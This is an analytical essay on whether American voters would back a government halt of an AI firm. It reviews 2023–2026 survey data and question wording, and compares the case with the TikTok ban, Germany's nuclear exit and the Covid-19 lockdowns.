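The AI Policy Institute describes the support for a ban in its own June 2026 survey as "a refusal of the unregulated alternative more than a call for prohibition". That reading suits the institute, though it also published figures that a campaign for a ban could have used. The ban in its question was temporary and applied to every firm, which makes it closer to a pause than to a halt. The institute's reading therefore does not settle how voters would respond to an order against one company.

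Voters who choose mandatory standards have arguably accepted some halts already. A standard is mandatory only if the government can enforce it, and a fine may not be enough to make a firm worth hundreds of billions of dollars comply. More than four in five voters in the same survey wanted a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems, and most of them presumably expected that someone would be allowed to use it. But the survey left open who would control the switch and what would justify using it, and people may disagree sharply about both.

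Many voters would also lose tools they use if a halt covered existing AI systems. Harbath's *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* reports that 53% of American voters use an AI tool at least once a week, and that 81% consider it essential or important for presidential candidates in 2028 to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. Harbath concludes that voters are adopting AI quickly but want guardrails. Regular users could support a halt on *training* a new model, which would not affect their current tools, and still resent an order that switched those tools off.

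Some statements that seem to support the mandate view fit the safeguards view at least as well. Carson spoke of public sentiment about "guardrails", and the Future of Life Institute described a mandate to proceed cautiously and involve scientific institutions. Neither statement implies that voters would reward an official for stopping a firm that had broken no rule.

### The business-power view

1. In a market economy, the government cannot order firms to invest or hire. It has to induce them.
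2. Firms invest and hire less when a policy threatens their profits, even if none of them lobbies or plans a protest.
3. Voters blame officials for the unemployment that follows.
4. Officials foresee this and avoid such policies, including ones that most voters favor.
5. (Added) Halting a leading AI firm would threaten enough investment to set off this reaction.

So a majority for a halt would make little difference to whether an official ordered one.

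The American political scientist Charles Lindblom made this argument in "The Market as Prison" in 1982. He had earlier been a pluralist, who saw politics as a contest among many groups. According to Social Science Works, he and other pluralists had assumed that no group held extraordinary power, but he changed his mind in the late 1970s. Lindblom called the market a prison because some policies bring a punishment that no one has to impose. Farrelly (2007), in *Lindblom on The Market As Prison*, illustrates this with the minimum wage. Doubling it overnight might appeal to some voters, but no party would do it, because unemployment and capital flight would follow automatically.

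Later writers have applied the idea to technology firms. Blokland, in *Politics is no Match for Business*, uses it to explain how the social democratic government of the German state of Brandenburg dealt with Elon Musk when Tesla opened a factory there. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) argues that President Trump sided with industry lobbyists against state regulation of AI, although more than 70% of likely voters wanted state and federal regulators involved. The political scientist Daniel Schiff similarly told The Verge that the public story about AI differed from "who actually has power".

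The American examples concern lobbying and access, but Lindblom's mechanism works without either. Campaign finance rules or a well-funded opposing group might weaken lobbyists, and AI safety groups already spend money on elections. Neither would stop investors from selling shares or canceling a data center if an official ordered a halt.

Lindblom's argument is stronger against restrictions on a whole industry than against a halt of one firm. If only one firm is halted, capital can follow its customers to rival firms, and much of the investment stays in the country. The punishment would be severe only if investors expected other firms to be halted next. They might, given how far AI shares fell after the midterms, before any new restriction had taken effect. But the Trump administration cut off two Anthropic models in June 2026, so dependence on investment does not rule out a halt. In Farrelly's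 summary, the market "represses (but does not completely stop) change", which allows for such cases.

### Where the views agree

All four views are consistent with most Americans wanting more regulation of AI, and none implies that AI already decides many votes. Even supporters of the mandate view tend to describe public support as an opportunity that politicians have yet to use.

People on all sides could also agree on which halts would be easier to order. A short halt with a stated safety condition puts less investment at risk, gives losses less time to accumulate and looks more like enforcing a standard. These are independent reasons for an official who doubts the mandate view to prefer such a halt. But such a halt may not be possible if nobody knows how to make the model safe or how long that will take.

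The shallow-support and business-power views can be hard to tell apart because both involve voters who punish unemployment. On the shallow-support view, an official orders a halt and then loses the public, while on the business-power view, the official expects trouble from investors and usually never orders one. A better-informed public might help in the first case, but in the second the official would also need some way to limit the economic damage.

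### The three points of dispute

The table shows how someone who held each view would answer the questions that divide them.

| View | Do people want a halt? | Would support survive losses? | Do officials follow majorities? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Yes, or they would accept one | Yes | Yes, because ignoring them costs votes |
| Shallow support | Many do, in the abstract | No | When enough people vote on the issue |
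| Safeguards | Only a limited or conditional one | The view does not depend on this | Yes, at least on safeguards |
| Business power | It makes little difference | It makes little difference | Rarely, when much investment is at stake |

**What people want.** A *forced-choice question*, which makes respondents choose between two policies, can show whether they prefer a halt to safety standards. A majority for the halt would be strong evidence for the mandate view. A majority for standards would be weaker evidence for the safeguards view, because people who prefer standards may also approve of a halt. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 66% chose standards and 21% chose the ban. If half of the people who chose standards would also approve of a halt, total approval for a halt would be 54%.

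A better test would ask people who prefer standards about two orders, one against a firm that had failed a safety test and one against a firm that had not. If they approved of only the first order, that would support the safeguards view. If they approved of both, that would support the mandate view, and if they disapproved of both, even the safeguards view would be too optimistic. The question should name the firm and mention that its rivals could continue.

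**Whether support survives losses.** The most useful evidence would come from polling the same people before and after a restriction that caused some of them to lose work or savings. If those who lost out still approved months later, that would be strong evidence for the mandate view, whereas a drop in approval mainly among them would be strong evidence for the shallow-support view. Asking people to imagine a loss is easier, but Jain's abortion example is a reason to doubt that they can predict their own reaction.

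Two results would be easy to misread. Approval could stay at 60% while the official lost the election, so pollsters would also have to measure votes. Demand for *further* restrictions could also fall because people felt the government had done enough, not because they regretted the halt. Political scientists call this pattern *thermostatic opinion*.

**Whether officials respond.** The informative cases are those in which voters and investors disagreed, with a clear majority wanting a policy that threatened investment. If officials usually adopted such policies, that would count against the business-power view. If they usually refused, that would support it, but only after researchers had ruled out the simpler explanation that few voters cared. To separate the two explanations, researchers could compare issues on which the majorities were similar in size but voters cared to different degrees.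 The results would fit the shallow-support view if officials defied investors only when voters cared intensely, and the business-power view if officials gave way to investors even then.

AI legislation so far does not distinguish these views. Cappelletti reported that the Sanders–Casar bill faced long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress, which could be due to the issue's low priority among voters, business power or party discipline. Londono expects the new Congress to be keener on regulation but notes that any bill would have to survive a presidential veto. If Congress passed a popular bill and President Trump vetoed it, the failure would be better evidence about one president than about officials in general. Data centers offer a clearer hint. Mamo noted that the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, who are from different parties, both grew more skeptical of data centers as the election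 approached. He took this as a sign of public pressure but admitted that he had not seen their private polls.

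## How support changes when the question names an alternative or a cost

A question about a single policy shows whether people prefer it to doing nothing in particular. Officials have to choose among several policies, each with drawbacks, so some pollsters name an alternative to the restriction or something the public would lose because of it. Support for a ban on stronger AI falls by two-thirds when respondents can choose mandatory safety standards instead. Naming a cost seems to affect support less, but the costs in these questions are milder than those a halt would impose.

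### Why agreement overstates support

In the 2023 AIMS survey, 71% supported regulation that slows AI, and 37% opposed it when asked a differently worded question. Correcting for acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree with whatever statement is presented, gives a true split of 67% to 33%, but only if everyone has an opinion. Many people probably have none about AI regulation. If a fifth of respondents had none, the bias added 14 points to each figure (71 plus 37, minus 80, divided by two), and the true split was 57% to 23%.

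Supporters lead by 34 points in both cases because an equal bias on both sides leaves the difference unchanged. The AIMS survey is therefore decent evidence that supporters outnumber opponents, but much weaker evidence that they make up more than 60% of the public.

Respondents also backed very different proposals at similar rates: 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans, 69% the six-month pause, and 72% a global ban on robot-human hybrids. Few respondents can have weighed the case for and against hybrids. Some of this support probably came from acquiescence and some from general unease about AI, and neither helps an official much in judging which policy people would still support if it required sacrifices.

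The answer options also affect the results. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys of American attitudes to AI. In a recent Pew survey, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned and 37% chose a middle option. Surveys without a middle option push such respondents to one side or the other. Still, all five surveys found more negative views than positive ones, so changes in wording seem to alter the size of the lead more easily than which side is ahead.

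### Standards, a ban or no rules

A forced-choice question avoids acquiescence bias because it has no single statement to agree with. The most useful set of such questions for judging support for a halt comes from the AI Policy Institute's survey of 10–11 June 2026. The institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the wording of every question.

The survey covered 1,007 likely voters from opt-in online panels, with a stated margin of error of 4.2 points. Heavy weighting made the sample less precise, so its margin is the same as that of a random sample of about 540 people. The margin doesn't account for any difference between people who volunteer for polls and people who don't. The AI Policy Institute reports that YouGov repeated some of its questions in 2023 and got similar results, which is mildly reassuring, though YouGov also relies on volunteers.

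Voters chose between pairs of policies:

- *No regulation*: AI developers would face no new rules, and users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity.
- *Regulatory guardrails*: companies would have to build safety and security measures into their most advanced models, including measures to stop AI from helping to make bioweapons or evading human control.
- *A ban*: building systems more powerful than today's would be illegal until further research proved them safe.

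The survey also had parallel questions about data centers in the respondent's own community. In each cell of the table, the first number is the share who chose the option named first, and the second is the share who chose the other option. The rest were unsure.

| Options | All voters | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails or no regulation | 78–8 | 82–7 | 77–9 | 74–8 |
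| Ban or no regulation | 63–17 | 73–11 | 56–24 | 60–17 |
| Guardrails or ban | 66–21 | 64–26 | 69–18 | 66–19 |
| No local data centers, or data centers without AI rules | 57–21 | 63–19 | 49–30 | 59–14 |
| Local data centers with guardrails, or none | 47–38 | 44–44 | 54–29 | 42–41 |
| Local data centers with guardrails, or without AI rules | 73–6 | 72–8 | 76–6 | 71–5 |

Guardrails beat both a ban and no regulation among Democrats, Republicans and independents. Support for a ban depended heavily on the alternative, with 63% choosing it over no regulation and 21% choosing it over guardrails. If the same voters answered both questions, at least two-thirds of those who chose the ban over no regulation did not choose it over guardrails. Most of these voters must have chosen guardrails, because only 13% were unsure.

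Democrats were 17 points more likely than Republicans to choose the ban when the alternative was no regulation, and 8 points more likely when the alternative was guardrails. The survey had only about 340 Republicans, so the 8-point gap could easily be due to chance, though the 17-point gap probably isn't.

In the survey, 82% of voters agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they could show that they could control it. When voters chose between guardrails and a ban that put much the same condition on systems more powerful than today's, 66% chose guardrails and 21% chose the ban. At least 48% of voters must therefore have agreed with the statement and also preferred guardrails to the ban (82 plus 66, minus 100). These answers can be consistent, because someone can believe that companies must prove control first and also think that mandatory guardrails are the way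 to make them do it.

The guardrails option described measures that would prevent AI from evading human control, so its appeal depended on believing that engineers know how to build them. An official considering a halt may be dealing with a model whose safeguards have failed, or one that nobody knows how to make safe. For that official, the alternative to a halt may be no effective rule at all, which is closer to the question in which the ban won 63% to 17%.

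But a firm facing a halt would almost certainly say that its safeguards worked, or that it could repair them in a few weeks. Voters who believed the firm would think they were choosing between a halt and guardrails. Support for a halt could plausibly fall anywhere between the 21% and 63% recorded for the ban, depending largely on whether voters thought a milder measure would work. That range is rough because the ban would apply to every company, while a halt would apply to one.

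The AI Policy Institute writes that its central questions presented regulation alongside the counterargument. That is true of many items in the survey, but the published wording of these three does not mention slower innovation, expense, China or any other drawback to the guardrails or the ban. The answers show what people choose when an alternative is available, but not how many would still choose a restriction that had drawbacks for them.

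As an advocacy group, the institute also had a reason to make regulation sound appealing. The word "guardrails" has positive connotations, and the institute described them as protecting against bioweapons. It mentioned no benefits of having no regulation, not even cheaper or better products. A more favorable description of no regulation would probably have narrowed the 78–8 result. Whether it would have affected the choice between guardrails and the ban is less clear, since the institute had less reason to favor one form of restriction so strongly over another.

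### Why the data-center ban held up better

When the question offered guardrails as an alternative, support for a ban on stronger AI fell from 63% to 21%. Support for a ban on local data centers fell less, from 57% to 38%, and among Democrats that ban tied with guardrails.

The likely reason is that guardrails on AI do not address much of what people dislike about data centers. The regulated option covered safety, security, transparency and help for displaced workers, but not electricity bills, water or noise, so a resident worried about those had no reason to switch. The ban on stronger AI had fewer supporters whose concerns the guardrails left out, since the guardrails were meant to address the same dangers as the ban.

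If that is right, a halt would keep more of its support among people with concerns that safety rules could not address, such as losing their own jobs. The 2026 votes against data centers would also be a poor guide to how people would vote on a halt.

### Slowing without stopping

Public preference for a middle course between unrestricted AI development and a halt predates the current debate. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) reviewed some 28 surveys from that year and concluded that most people supported a pause on some AI development but not a ban on AI. Such a pause may appeal to people partly because it leaves existing products alone.

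In June 2024 the AI Policy Institute found that 75% of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach" over moving quickly to build the most powerful systems. Its director, Daniel Colson, said the public did not see stopping AI development as an option and wanted a "third path" of development with guardrails, according to Tech Newsday's *US voters strongly prefer a cautious approach to AI*. Colson conceded this even though he wants AI restricted, and the institute's 2026 results are consistent with what he said.

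The September 2026 CBS News poll found the same preference: Americans as a whole wanted AI development to slow rather than stop, even though most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. They were also optimistic about scientific advances from AI and concerned that it might take jobs. Hope for new medicines or materials is a sensible reason to prefer slowing, since stopping might give up those advances rather than just delay them.

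In the Quinnipiac poll that same month, 30% chose a temporary stop, somewhat more than the 21% who chose the ban over guardrails in June. Quinnipiac's wording sounds less drastic because it describes a step that companies would take and does not mention making anything illegal. Probably between a fifth and a third of Americans choose a temporary stop when something milder is on the list. Others might accept a stop as a second choice.

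### Questions that state a cost

Naming a cost of slowing AI could reduce support even when the question offers no alternative. Some pollsters have tested this by giving respondents a reason to want AI sooner.

In the 2025 Axios Harris poll, 77% wanted companies to create AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs. The other 23% wanted quick development, even if that meant mistakes. Axios' *Americans to business* reported that the majority was largest among baby boomers, at 91%, and smallest among millennials, at 63%. The wording favored caution because it paired slow development with getting AI right and fast development with mistakes. Real policies can't guarantee that slowing down will get AI right, and a halt could delay a breakthrough for a year and leave the model no safer.

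Losing ground to China is a more serious cost, since officials who oppose restrictions raise it so often. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters favored a careful approach to manage potential risks, and two in ten preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. The question did not specify that a careful approach would let China catch up, so people who wanted both safety and an American lead could choose it without giving up the lead.

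In its June 2026 survey, the AI Policy Institute described the downside more bluntly when it asked about shared international safety standards. It told voters that opponents say such agreements could slow American progress while adversaries like China continue without restrictions. Overall, 55% of voters supported the standards and 26% opposed them, with only 49% of Republicans in favor. This was the lowest support for any of the eight proposals the institute asked voters to support or oppose. By comparison, 71% supported a bill requiring safety tests before release, although voters were also told that opponents said it would slow innovation and give the government too much control.

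The 16-point difference suggests that the China argument reduces support more than a general warning about slower innovation does. How much more is unclear, because the policies differed and the question on international standards also included a warning about foreign influence over American companies. Still, 55% is a lot of support after such a warning. A halt would draw the same warning, without the reassurance that other countries were accepting the same rules.

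Public concern about America's strategic advantage could also help an official who ordered a halt. In the same survey, 71% gave priority to keeping powerful AI away from America's enemies and maintaining the country's advantage, while 17% gave priority to giving developers freedom to innovate. The two security goals can conflict. Halting a model that foreign hackers were about to steal would keep it from America's enemies but might reduce the country's advantage. Voters did not have to choose between the two goals, so both the official and the official's opponents could cite the 71% as support.

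In Verasight's January 2024 poll, *More Americans want to slow AI development than speed it up*, respondents read that some people wanted to speed AI up because it would make lives better and economies richer, and that others wanted to slow it down because of safety risks. Only 47% favored slowing it down, while 24% favored speeding it up and 29% took neither side.

Much of the gap between that result and the AI Policy Institute's higher figure of 72% in August 2023 comes from the middle option. Among people who took a side in the Verasight poll, 66% favored slowing. When the institute tried a more detailed version of its question, support for slowing down stayed at 72%, while support for speeding up rose from 8% to 15%. Arguments for faster AI seem to persuade some people who had no view, but there is less evidence that they sway people who already wanted caution.

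The table puts the main results together.

| Poll | Reason to go faster or restrict less | Favor caution | Against | Neither or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, January 2024 | Better lives and richer economies | 47% | 24% | 29% |
| Axios, 2025 | Earlier breakthroughs | 77% | 23% | – |
| Balara, December 2025 | Staying ahead of countries like China | About 80% | About 20% | – |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026: focus on safety review | Quick development and a lead over foreign competitors | 69% | 19% | 12% |
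| AI Policy Institute, June 2026: tests before release | Faster innovation and less government control | 71% | 13% | 16% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026: shared international standards | Avoiding limits that China would not face | 55% | 26% | 19% |

More respondents chose caution every time, by margins of 23 to about 60 points. Polls that ask about priorities in general terms have found similar views. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reported that 77% of voters called it extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation. Gallup, working with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank focused on technological competition, found that Americans wanted the country to advance in AI and also prioritized rules for safety and data security.

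Respondents in the AP-NORC survey rated each goal separately, without having to choose between them. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports majorities for both economic growth and human control of AI, so some respondents must want both. A halt could force those people to choose, and the ratings give little indication of which goal they would give up.

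### Loaded wording

Some questions name a group that would lose out and that few respondents want to defend. Blue Rose Research (2026), a polling firm that works mainly for Democrats, surveyed 6,265 people through online panels in December 2025. It asked whether America was rigged for the elite, with big corporations and the wealthy playing by their own rules, or mostly fair to people who worked hard. Respondents chose "rigged" by 64% to 26%. Among Kamala Harris voters, 88% chose it, as did 41% of Trump voters.

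Each answer combines several claims, so someone who thinks that corporations get special treatment but that hard work usually pays off has no accurate answer. They might choose "rigged" because they agree with the part about corporations, and would then be counted as believing that *only* the elite can get ahead.

The same thing would happen if a pollster asked whether the government should side with workers or with AI companies. Most people would pick workers, but some would do so because they resent large companies, for reasons unrelated to the pace of AI. The result would therefore not show that most people support halting a model.

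An official could still draw on that resentment, because campaigns do not have to use neutral wording. But opponents of a halt could use loaded wording too, by talking about electricians sent home from a half-built data center or retired teachers whose pension funds had lost money. Neutral questions may therefore be a poor guide to opinion during a fight over a halt, even if they measure it accurately beforehand.

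### The missing costs

None of the trade-offs described above mentions people losing work or savings because of a restriction. Most people would hardly notice delayed breakthroughs, slower innovation or a narrower lead over China, but they would notice a layoff or a smaller retirement account. The large majorities for caution therefore show that people will give up gains they have not yet had, but they are weak evidence of how people would react to losing something they already have.

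Answers to a question about jobs would also depend on what people already believe about AI. Nearly eight in ten Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next decade, and only 6% expect an increase, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. If a pollster told these people that a halt would eliminate 10,000 jobs, many would reply that the AI would have eliminated more. Only 27% trust businesses to use AI responsibly, so a company that warned that a halt would cause layoffs might not convince them either.

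Public belief that AI will take jobs would only partly protect an official who ordered a halt. Someone who expects AI to take jobs in ten years can still be furious about losing one to a halt this month, and that expectation gives them no reason to accept a fall in share prices. A good poll would test the two losses separately by asking some respondents about a halt that eliminated jobs, others about a halt that lowered the value of retirement accounts, and a third group about a halt with no stated losses.

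### Conjoint experiments

A *conjoint experiment* can test several features of a policy at once. Respondents see two invented policies side by side and pick the one they prefer, usually several times. A computer sets each feature at random, so policies that put safety first and policies that put innovation first are equally likely to have any other given feature. If the safety-first policies win more often, the priority on safety must be the cause.

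Unlike asking about each feature separately, this method prevents respondents from approving of everything. Because several features change at once, it is also harder for them to tell which answer would make them look sensible or kind. The method also measures how much each feature matters compared with the others.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran such an experiment in December 2025 with 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Their proposals had three features with two values each, which makes eight possible proposals:

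- the aim, which was either safety or innovation
- who was in charge, either governments or technology companies
- the level, either national or international

Each respondent judged proposals about AI in the workplace, in policing and in war, after reading a balanced account of the benefits and risks.

Proposals aimed at safety were 12 percentage points more likely to win than those aimed at innovation. The other two features each made a difference of about 3 points, with respondents leaning toward governments and international rules.

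The 12-point difference means that safety proposals won about 56% of the time and innovation proposals about 44%, since one proposal in every pair wins and the two win rates therefore average 50%. In roughly half of the pairs, both proposals had the same aim, so the aim could not decide the winner. If the computer drew the two proposals independently, safety won about 62% of the pairs in which the aims differed (half of 62 plus half of 50 is 56).

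A lead of 62 to 38 is clear but much smaller than the 77 to 23 that Axios Harris found. Some of the difference must come from the six countries other than the United States, some of which showed a weaker preference for safety. But respondents in a conjoint experiment also consider other features, and they don't see one option described as getting it right and the other as making mistakes. The smaller figure is probably closer to the weight people give safety when they consider several things at once, as they do in an election.

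The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, and more modest in India. In China the result leaned the same way but could have been due to chance. American respondents also preferred government authority to self-regulation by companies, which is encouraging for an official ordering a halt. Across all seven countries, however, people did not clearly prefer either approach for AI in the workplace. Support for government control was clearer in policing and war, so the public might be more receptive to a halt justified by the threat of AI-assisted attacks than to one meant to protect office jobs.

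Lundgren and Tallberg found no link between support for regulation and either trust in government or political ideology. In the AIMS data, however, Americans who trusted the government more were more likely to support slowing AI. The two results may be compatible, because almost anyone can support regulation in general, whereas supporting a slowdown requires trusting the government with a stronger power, and supporting a halt would require more trust still.

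Educated, well-paid professionals and managers favored safety over innovation somewhat less strongly than other people did. Senior officials and most of their advisers belong to this group, so they could easily underestimate how much the wider public cares about safety if they judge by their colleagues.

The experiment provides only limited evidence about support for a halt. One competing proposal was aimed at innovation, but respondents were not told what they would lose by rejecting it. Every proposal was also a form of regulation, and respondents mostly liked the options, rating even those with less popular features above the midpoint of a seven-point scale.

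### What stated trade-offs can predict

Researchers could use the same method to measure how support for a halt changes with how long it lasts, whether the firm had failed a safety test, how many people lose their jobs and how far a typical retirement account falls. Suppose, using invented approval figures, that 60% approved of a halt with no losses and 45% approved of one that cut retirement accounts by 10%. If support fell in a straight line, each 1% loss would lower approval by 1.5 points, and the majority would disappear at a loss of about 6.7%. A fall of 4.4%, the S&P 500's loss on 5 November 2026, would leave approval at about 53%. An official could make the same calculation with real approval figures.

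Such an experiment would probably be better at ranking different kinds of halt than at predicting approval of any of them. Respondents judge every version under the same artificial conditions, so if they prefer a halt that ends after a safety test to an open-ended one, there is a fair chance that voters would too. The level of approval is harder to predict, because a survey has to state the benefit of the halt as well as its cost. Most respondents would accept, for the sake of the question, that the halt prevented a dangerous model from running, but after a real halt the firm and its allies would deny that the model had been dangerous.

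Opinion may also change before any official has to act. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who saw AI as risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally gave safety a higher priority. They expect preferences to shift as people experience AI, much as support for nuclear regulation has shifted in response to events. An AI-assisted attack could make voters willing to give up far more for safety than they would today, and a few years without serious incidents, in which AI mostly helped them, could make them willing to give up less.

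The larger difficulty is that a survey question presents the losses and the benefit together, whereas after a halt people would feel the losses first and might never see the benefit. If respondents cannot imagine this when they answer, restrictions that have already caused people losses are better evidence than surveys.

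## What happened to public support when restrictions began to hurt

Three restrictions give a rough test of the claim that public support collapses once a restriction begins to hurt people. In 2024 the United States passed a law to ban the video app TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. Germany closed its last nuclear reactors in 2023, twelve years after voting to do so. In spring 2020, most American states ordered people to stay at home to slow the spread of Covid-19. Support for the TikTok ban and the nuclear exit fell a long way, while support for the Covid-19 restrictions lasted even though people lost far more under them.

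### The TikTok ban

In March 2023, 50% of American adults supported a government ban on TikTok, 22% opposed one and 28% were unsure. The main worry was that China's government could access users' data. Pew Research Center conducted the survey in the days before and after TikTok's chief executive testified to Congress (CNN, 2023), so the alleged danger was in the news.

Pew repeated the question three times. *Support for TikTok ban declining among US adults* (NewsNation) gives the fall 2023 result, and the later results are in *Support for a U.S. TikTok ban continues to decline* (McClain and Dawson, 2024) and *Fewer Americans now support TikTok ban* (McClain, 2025).

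| Share supporting a ban | March 2023 | Fall 2023 | Summer 2024 | Early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 50% | 38% | 32% | 34% |
| Republicans | 60% | – | 42% | 39% |
| Democrats | 43% | 29% | 24% | 30% |
| TikTok users | 19% | – | 10% | 12% |
| Non-users | 60% | – | 42% | 45% |

Support for banning TikTok fell by 18 points between March 2023 and summer 2024, and 12 points of that drop came by fall 2023. Congress had not yet passed the law, which President Biden signed in April 2024. Donald Trump, who had tried to ban the app in 2020, did not publicly oppose a ban until March 2024. Neither the approaching loss of the app nor Trump's change of position can explain the 12-point drop, which came before both.

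The party figures also suggest that Trump was not the main cause. By summer 2024 support had dropped 18 points among Republicans and 19 among Democrats, though his influence should have been mostly on Republicans. He may have had a small effect later. Between summer 2024 and early 2025, while he was working to keep the app available, support fell by 3 points among Republicans and rose by 6 among Democrats.

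Most of the people who changed their minds did not use TikTok. Pew's figures imply that about a quarter of adults used it in 2023 and just under a third in 2024. If those shares are right, falling support among non-users accounts for about 13 points of the 18-point drop in support for a ban. Falling support among users accounts for 2 or 3 points, and growth in the number of users accounts for the rest.

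Fading alarm is a better explanation. The share of adults who saw TikTok as a threat to national security fell from 59% in May 2023 to 49% in early 2025, and from 70% to 54% among Republicans. Many former supporters seem to have become unsure before they became opponents. By summer 2024 the unsure share had risen by 11 points and opposition by only 6. Opposition then grew to 32% as the unsure share shrank. A lot of the original support was probably a reaction to a week of bad news about the company.

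Some opponents of restricting TikTok were concerned about what people would lose. In early 2025, 63% of opponents cited losing the information and entertainment on TikTok as a major reason for their view, and 48% cited harm to people who relied on it for income. But free speech was the most common reason, at 74%, and 61% said there was too little evidence that TikTok was a threat.

People may also have doubted that they would lose the app. McClain and Dawson found that in summer 2024, half of adults thought a ban unlikely and 31% thought it likely. The doubters were right. The Supreme Court upheld the law on 17 January 2025, and TikTok shut down for American users the next evening, but it was back within a day. Trump took office on 20 January and ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days. He extended the delay in April and June, and twice in September. In January 2026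 TikTok's owner, ByteDance, transferred the American business to a joint venture controlled mainly by other investors and kept a stake of just under 20%.

Pew's last poll came about five weeks after the blackout, and support was no lower than the previous summer. That is mild evidence against a collapse, but half a day without an app is a very small loss. The case is better evidence of how fast support for restricting one company can fade when no harm appears. Support for the ban fell by about a quarter between March and fall 2023. If a halt began with 64% approval and lost supporters at the same rate, approval would fall to 49% in about half a year.

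The TikTok law also let the company comply through a sale. Trump could keep postponing the ban in the hope of a sale, and the eventual sale spared him from choosing between enforcing the law and abandoning it. An AI halt that ended when the firm met a safety condition would give an official a similar way out, if the firm could meet the condition.

### Germany's nuclear exit

On 30 June 2011, less than four months after the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan, the German parliament voted 513 to 79 to close every reactor by the end of 2022. The conservative CDU/CSU, the liberal FDP, the Social Democrats (SPD) and the Greens voted in favor, according to Umweltbundesamt's *Bundestag beschließt Atomausstieg*.

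The longest series on the decision comes from Institut für Demoskopie Allensbach's *Die Beurteilung der Kernenergie vor dem Hintergrund der Klimadebatte* (2021). The share of Germans who called the nuclear exit right fell from 73% in 2012 to 70% in 2014, 65% in 2016, 60% in 2019 and 56% in May 2021. A pro-nuclear association and an employers' group paid for the 2021 survey, but the question was the same each time. Clean Energy Wire's *Majority of Germans still in favour of nuclear phase-out* (2016) reported 70% support in a YouGov poll for a green power company. That is about 5 points above Allensbach's 2016 figure, and the sponsor or the method may explain the difference.

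Support for the nuclear exit was therefore falling by about 2 points a year well before the energy crisis. Memories of Fukushima were fading, and concern about the climate had given people a new reason to keep the reactors. In the 2021 survey, 42% liked the idea of using nuclear power for longer to give up coal sooner, and 34% did not. Nearly a third of those who thought the exit was right also liked the idea.

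Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and Germany had to replace much of its gas supply at very high prices. By April, 53% of Germans wanted the nuclear reactors to stay open for the time being, DW reported. In August, 67% of respondents to an online poll favored running them for another five years, according to World Nuclear News' *Wide public support for keeping German reactors online, say polls*.

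Business Standard's *Majority of Germans oppose imminent nuclear phase-out, says survey* (2023) reports that only a third of respondents to a poll for the broadcaster ARD thought it was right to close Germany's last three reactors, which shut down on 15 April 2023. EnergyWatch's *The last German nuclear plants shut down against majority consensus* reports another poll, in which 37% thought the closure was right and 52% thought it was wrong. If the earlier trend had continued, about 52% would have called the exit right that spring. The crisis and the political fight over it may have lowered support by another 15 to 19 points. This estimate is rough because it compares polls by different pollsters, and because asking about closing reactors this week differs from asking about a decision made years ago.

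Many of the people who objected wanted a delay. Clean Energy Wire's *Two thirds of Germans against shutting down last nuclear power plants* reports that in a YouGov poll that April, 26% wanted the complete exit, 32% wanted the reactors to run for a limited time and 33% wanted them to run indefinitely. The first two groups, 58% in total, still accepted that nuclear power would end.

The nuclear exit had caused very little of people's hardship. Nuclear plants supplied about 6% of Germany's electricity in 2022. Clean Energy Wire's *Nuclear controversy flares up as Germany shuts down last reactors* cites an analysis that found keeping the reactors on over the winter had cut gas consumption by only about 0.3%. Greenpeace, which opposes nuclear power, commissioned that analysis, but even a figure several times larger would be small. A restriction can evidently lose majority support because it threatens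 to make an existing problem slightly worse.

Opinion also changed very unevenly. The table compares the 2021 survey with a March 2026 survey published in SINUS-Institut's *40 Jahre Tschernobyl* (2026).

| Share calling the exit right | May 2021 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 56% | 40% |
| CDU/CSU | 55% | 32% |
| SPD | 59% | 62% |
| Greens | 80% | 80% |
| The Left | 47% | 69% |
| AfD | 29% | 9% |

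High energy prices affected voters of every party, but support for the nuclear exit fell only on the right. CDU/CSU politicians had voted for the exit in 2011 but were campaigning against it by 2022, and their voters turned against it too. Support barely changed among SPD and Green voters, whose leaders carried the exit out. This looks like voters following their leaders, though leaders could also have followed voters, or people could have switched to a party that shared their view. The surveys used different methods, and the subsamples for the smaller parties were tiny in 2021.

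The government closed the reactors anyway. Chancellor Olaf Scholz delayed the closure by three and a half months after a long dispute in his coalition. The FDP and CDU/CSU had wanted to wait until mid-2024, according to OSW, a Polish research center. Scholz's ministers said the 2011 law obliged them to go ahead, and one operator said it lacked the fuel rods and staff to continue. The law and years of physical preparation kept the policy in place after it had lost majority support. An AI halt would lack that protection, because an official could withdraw the order in a day and the firm could switch its computers back on.

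### Covid-19 restrictions in spring 2020

President Trump declared a national emergency on 13 March 2020, and within a few weeks more than 40 states had told residents to stay at home. Unemployment rose from 3.5% in February to nearly 15% in April, the highest rate since the monthly figures began in 1948. The S&P 500 lost about a third of its value between 19 February and 23 March.

Most people continued to support the restrictions. In mid-April, AP-NORC found that 61% thought the limits in their area were about right, 26% thought they did not go far enough and 12% thought they went too far. Pew asked whether people worried more that states would lift restrictions too quickly or not quickly enough, and 66% said "too quickly" in early April, 68% around the start of May and 69% around the start of August, more than four months after the first stay-at-home orders.

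AP-NORC found that support for stay-at-home orders, the harshest measure, fell from about eight in ten respondents in April to about six in ten in mid-May. The drop suggests that majority support for restrictions in general can last longer than majority support for any particular one.

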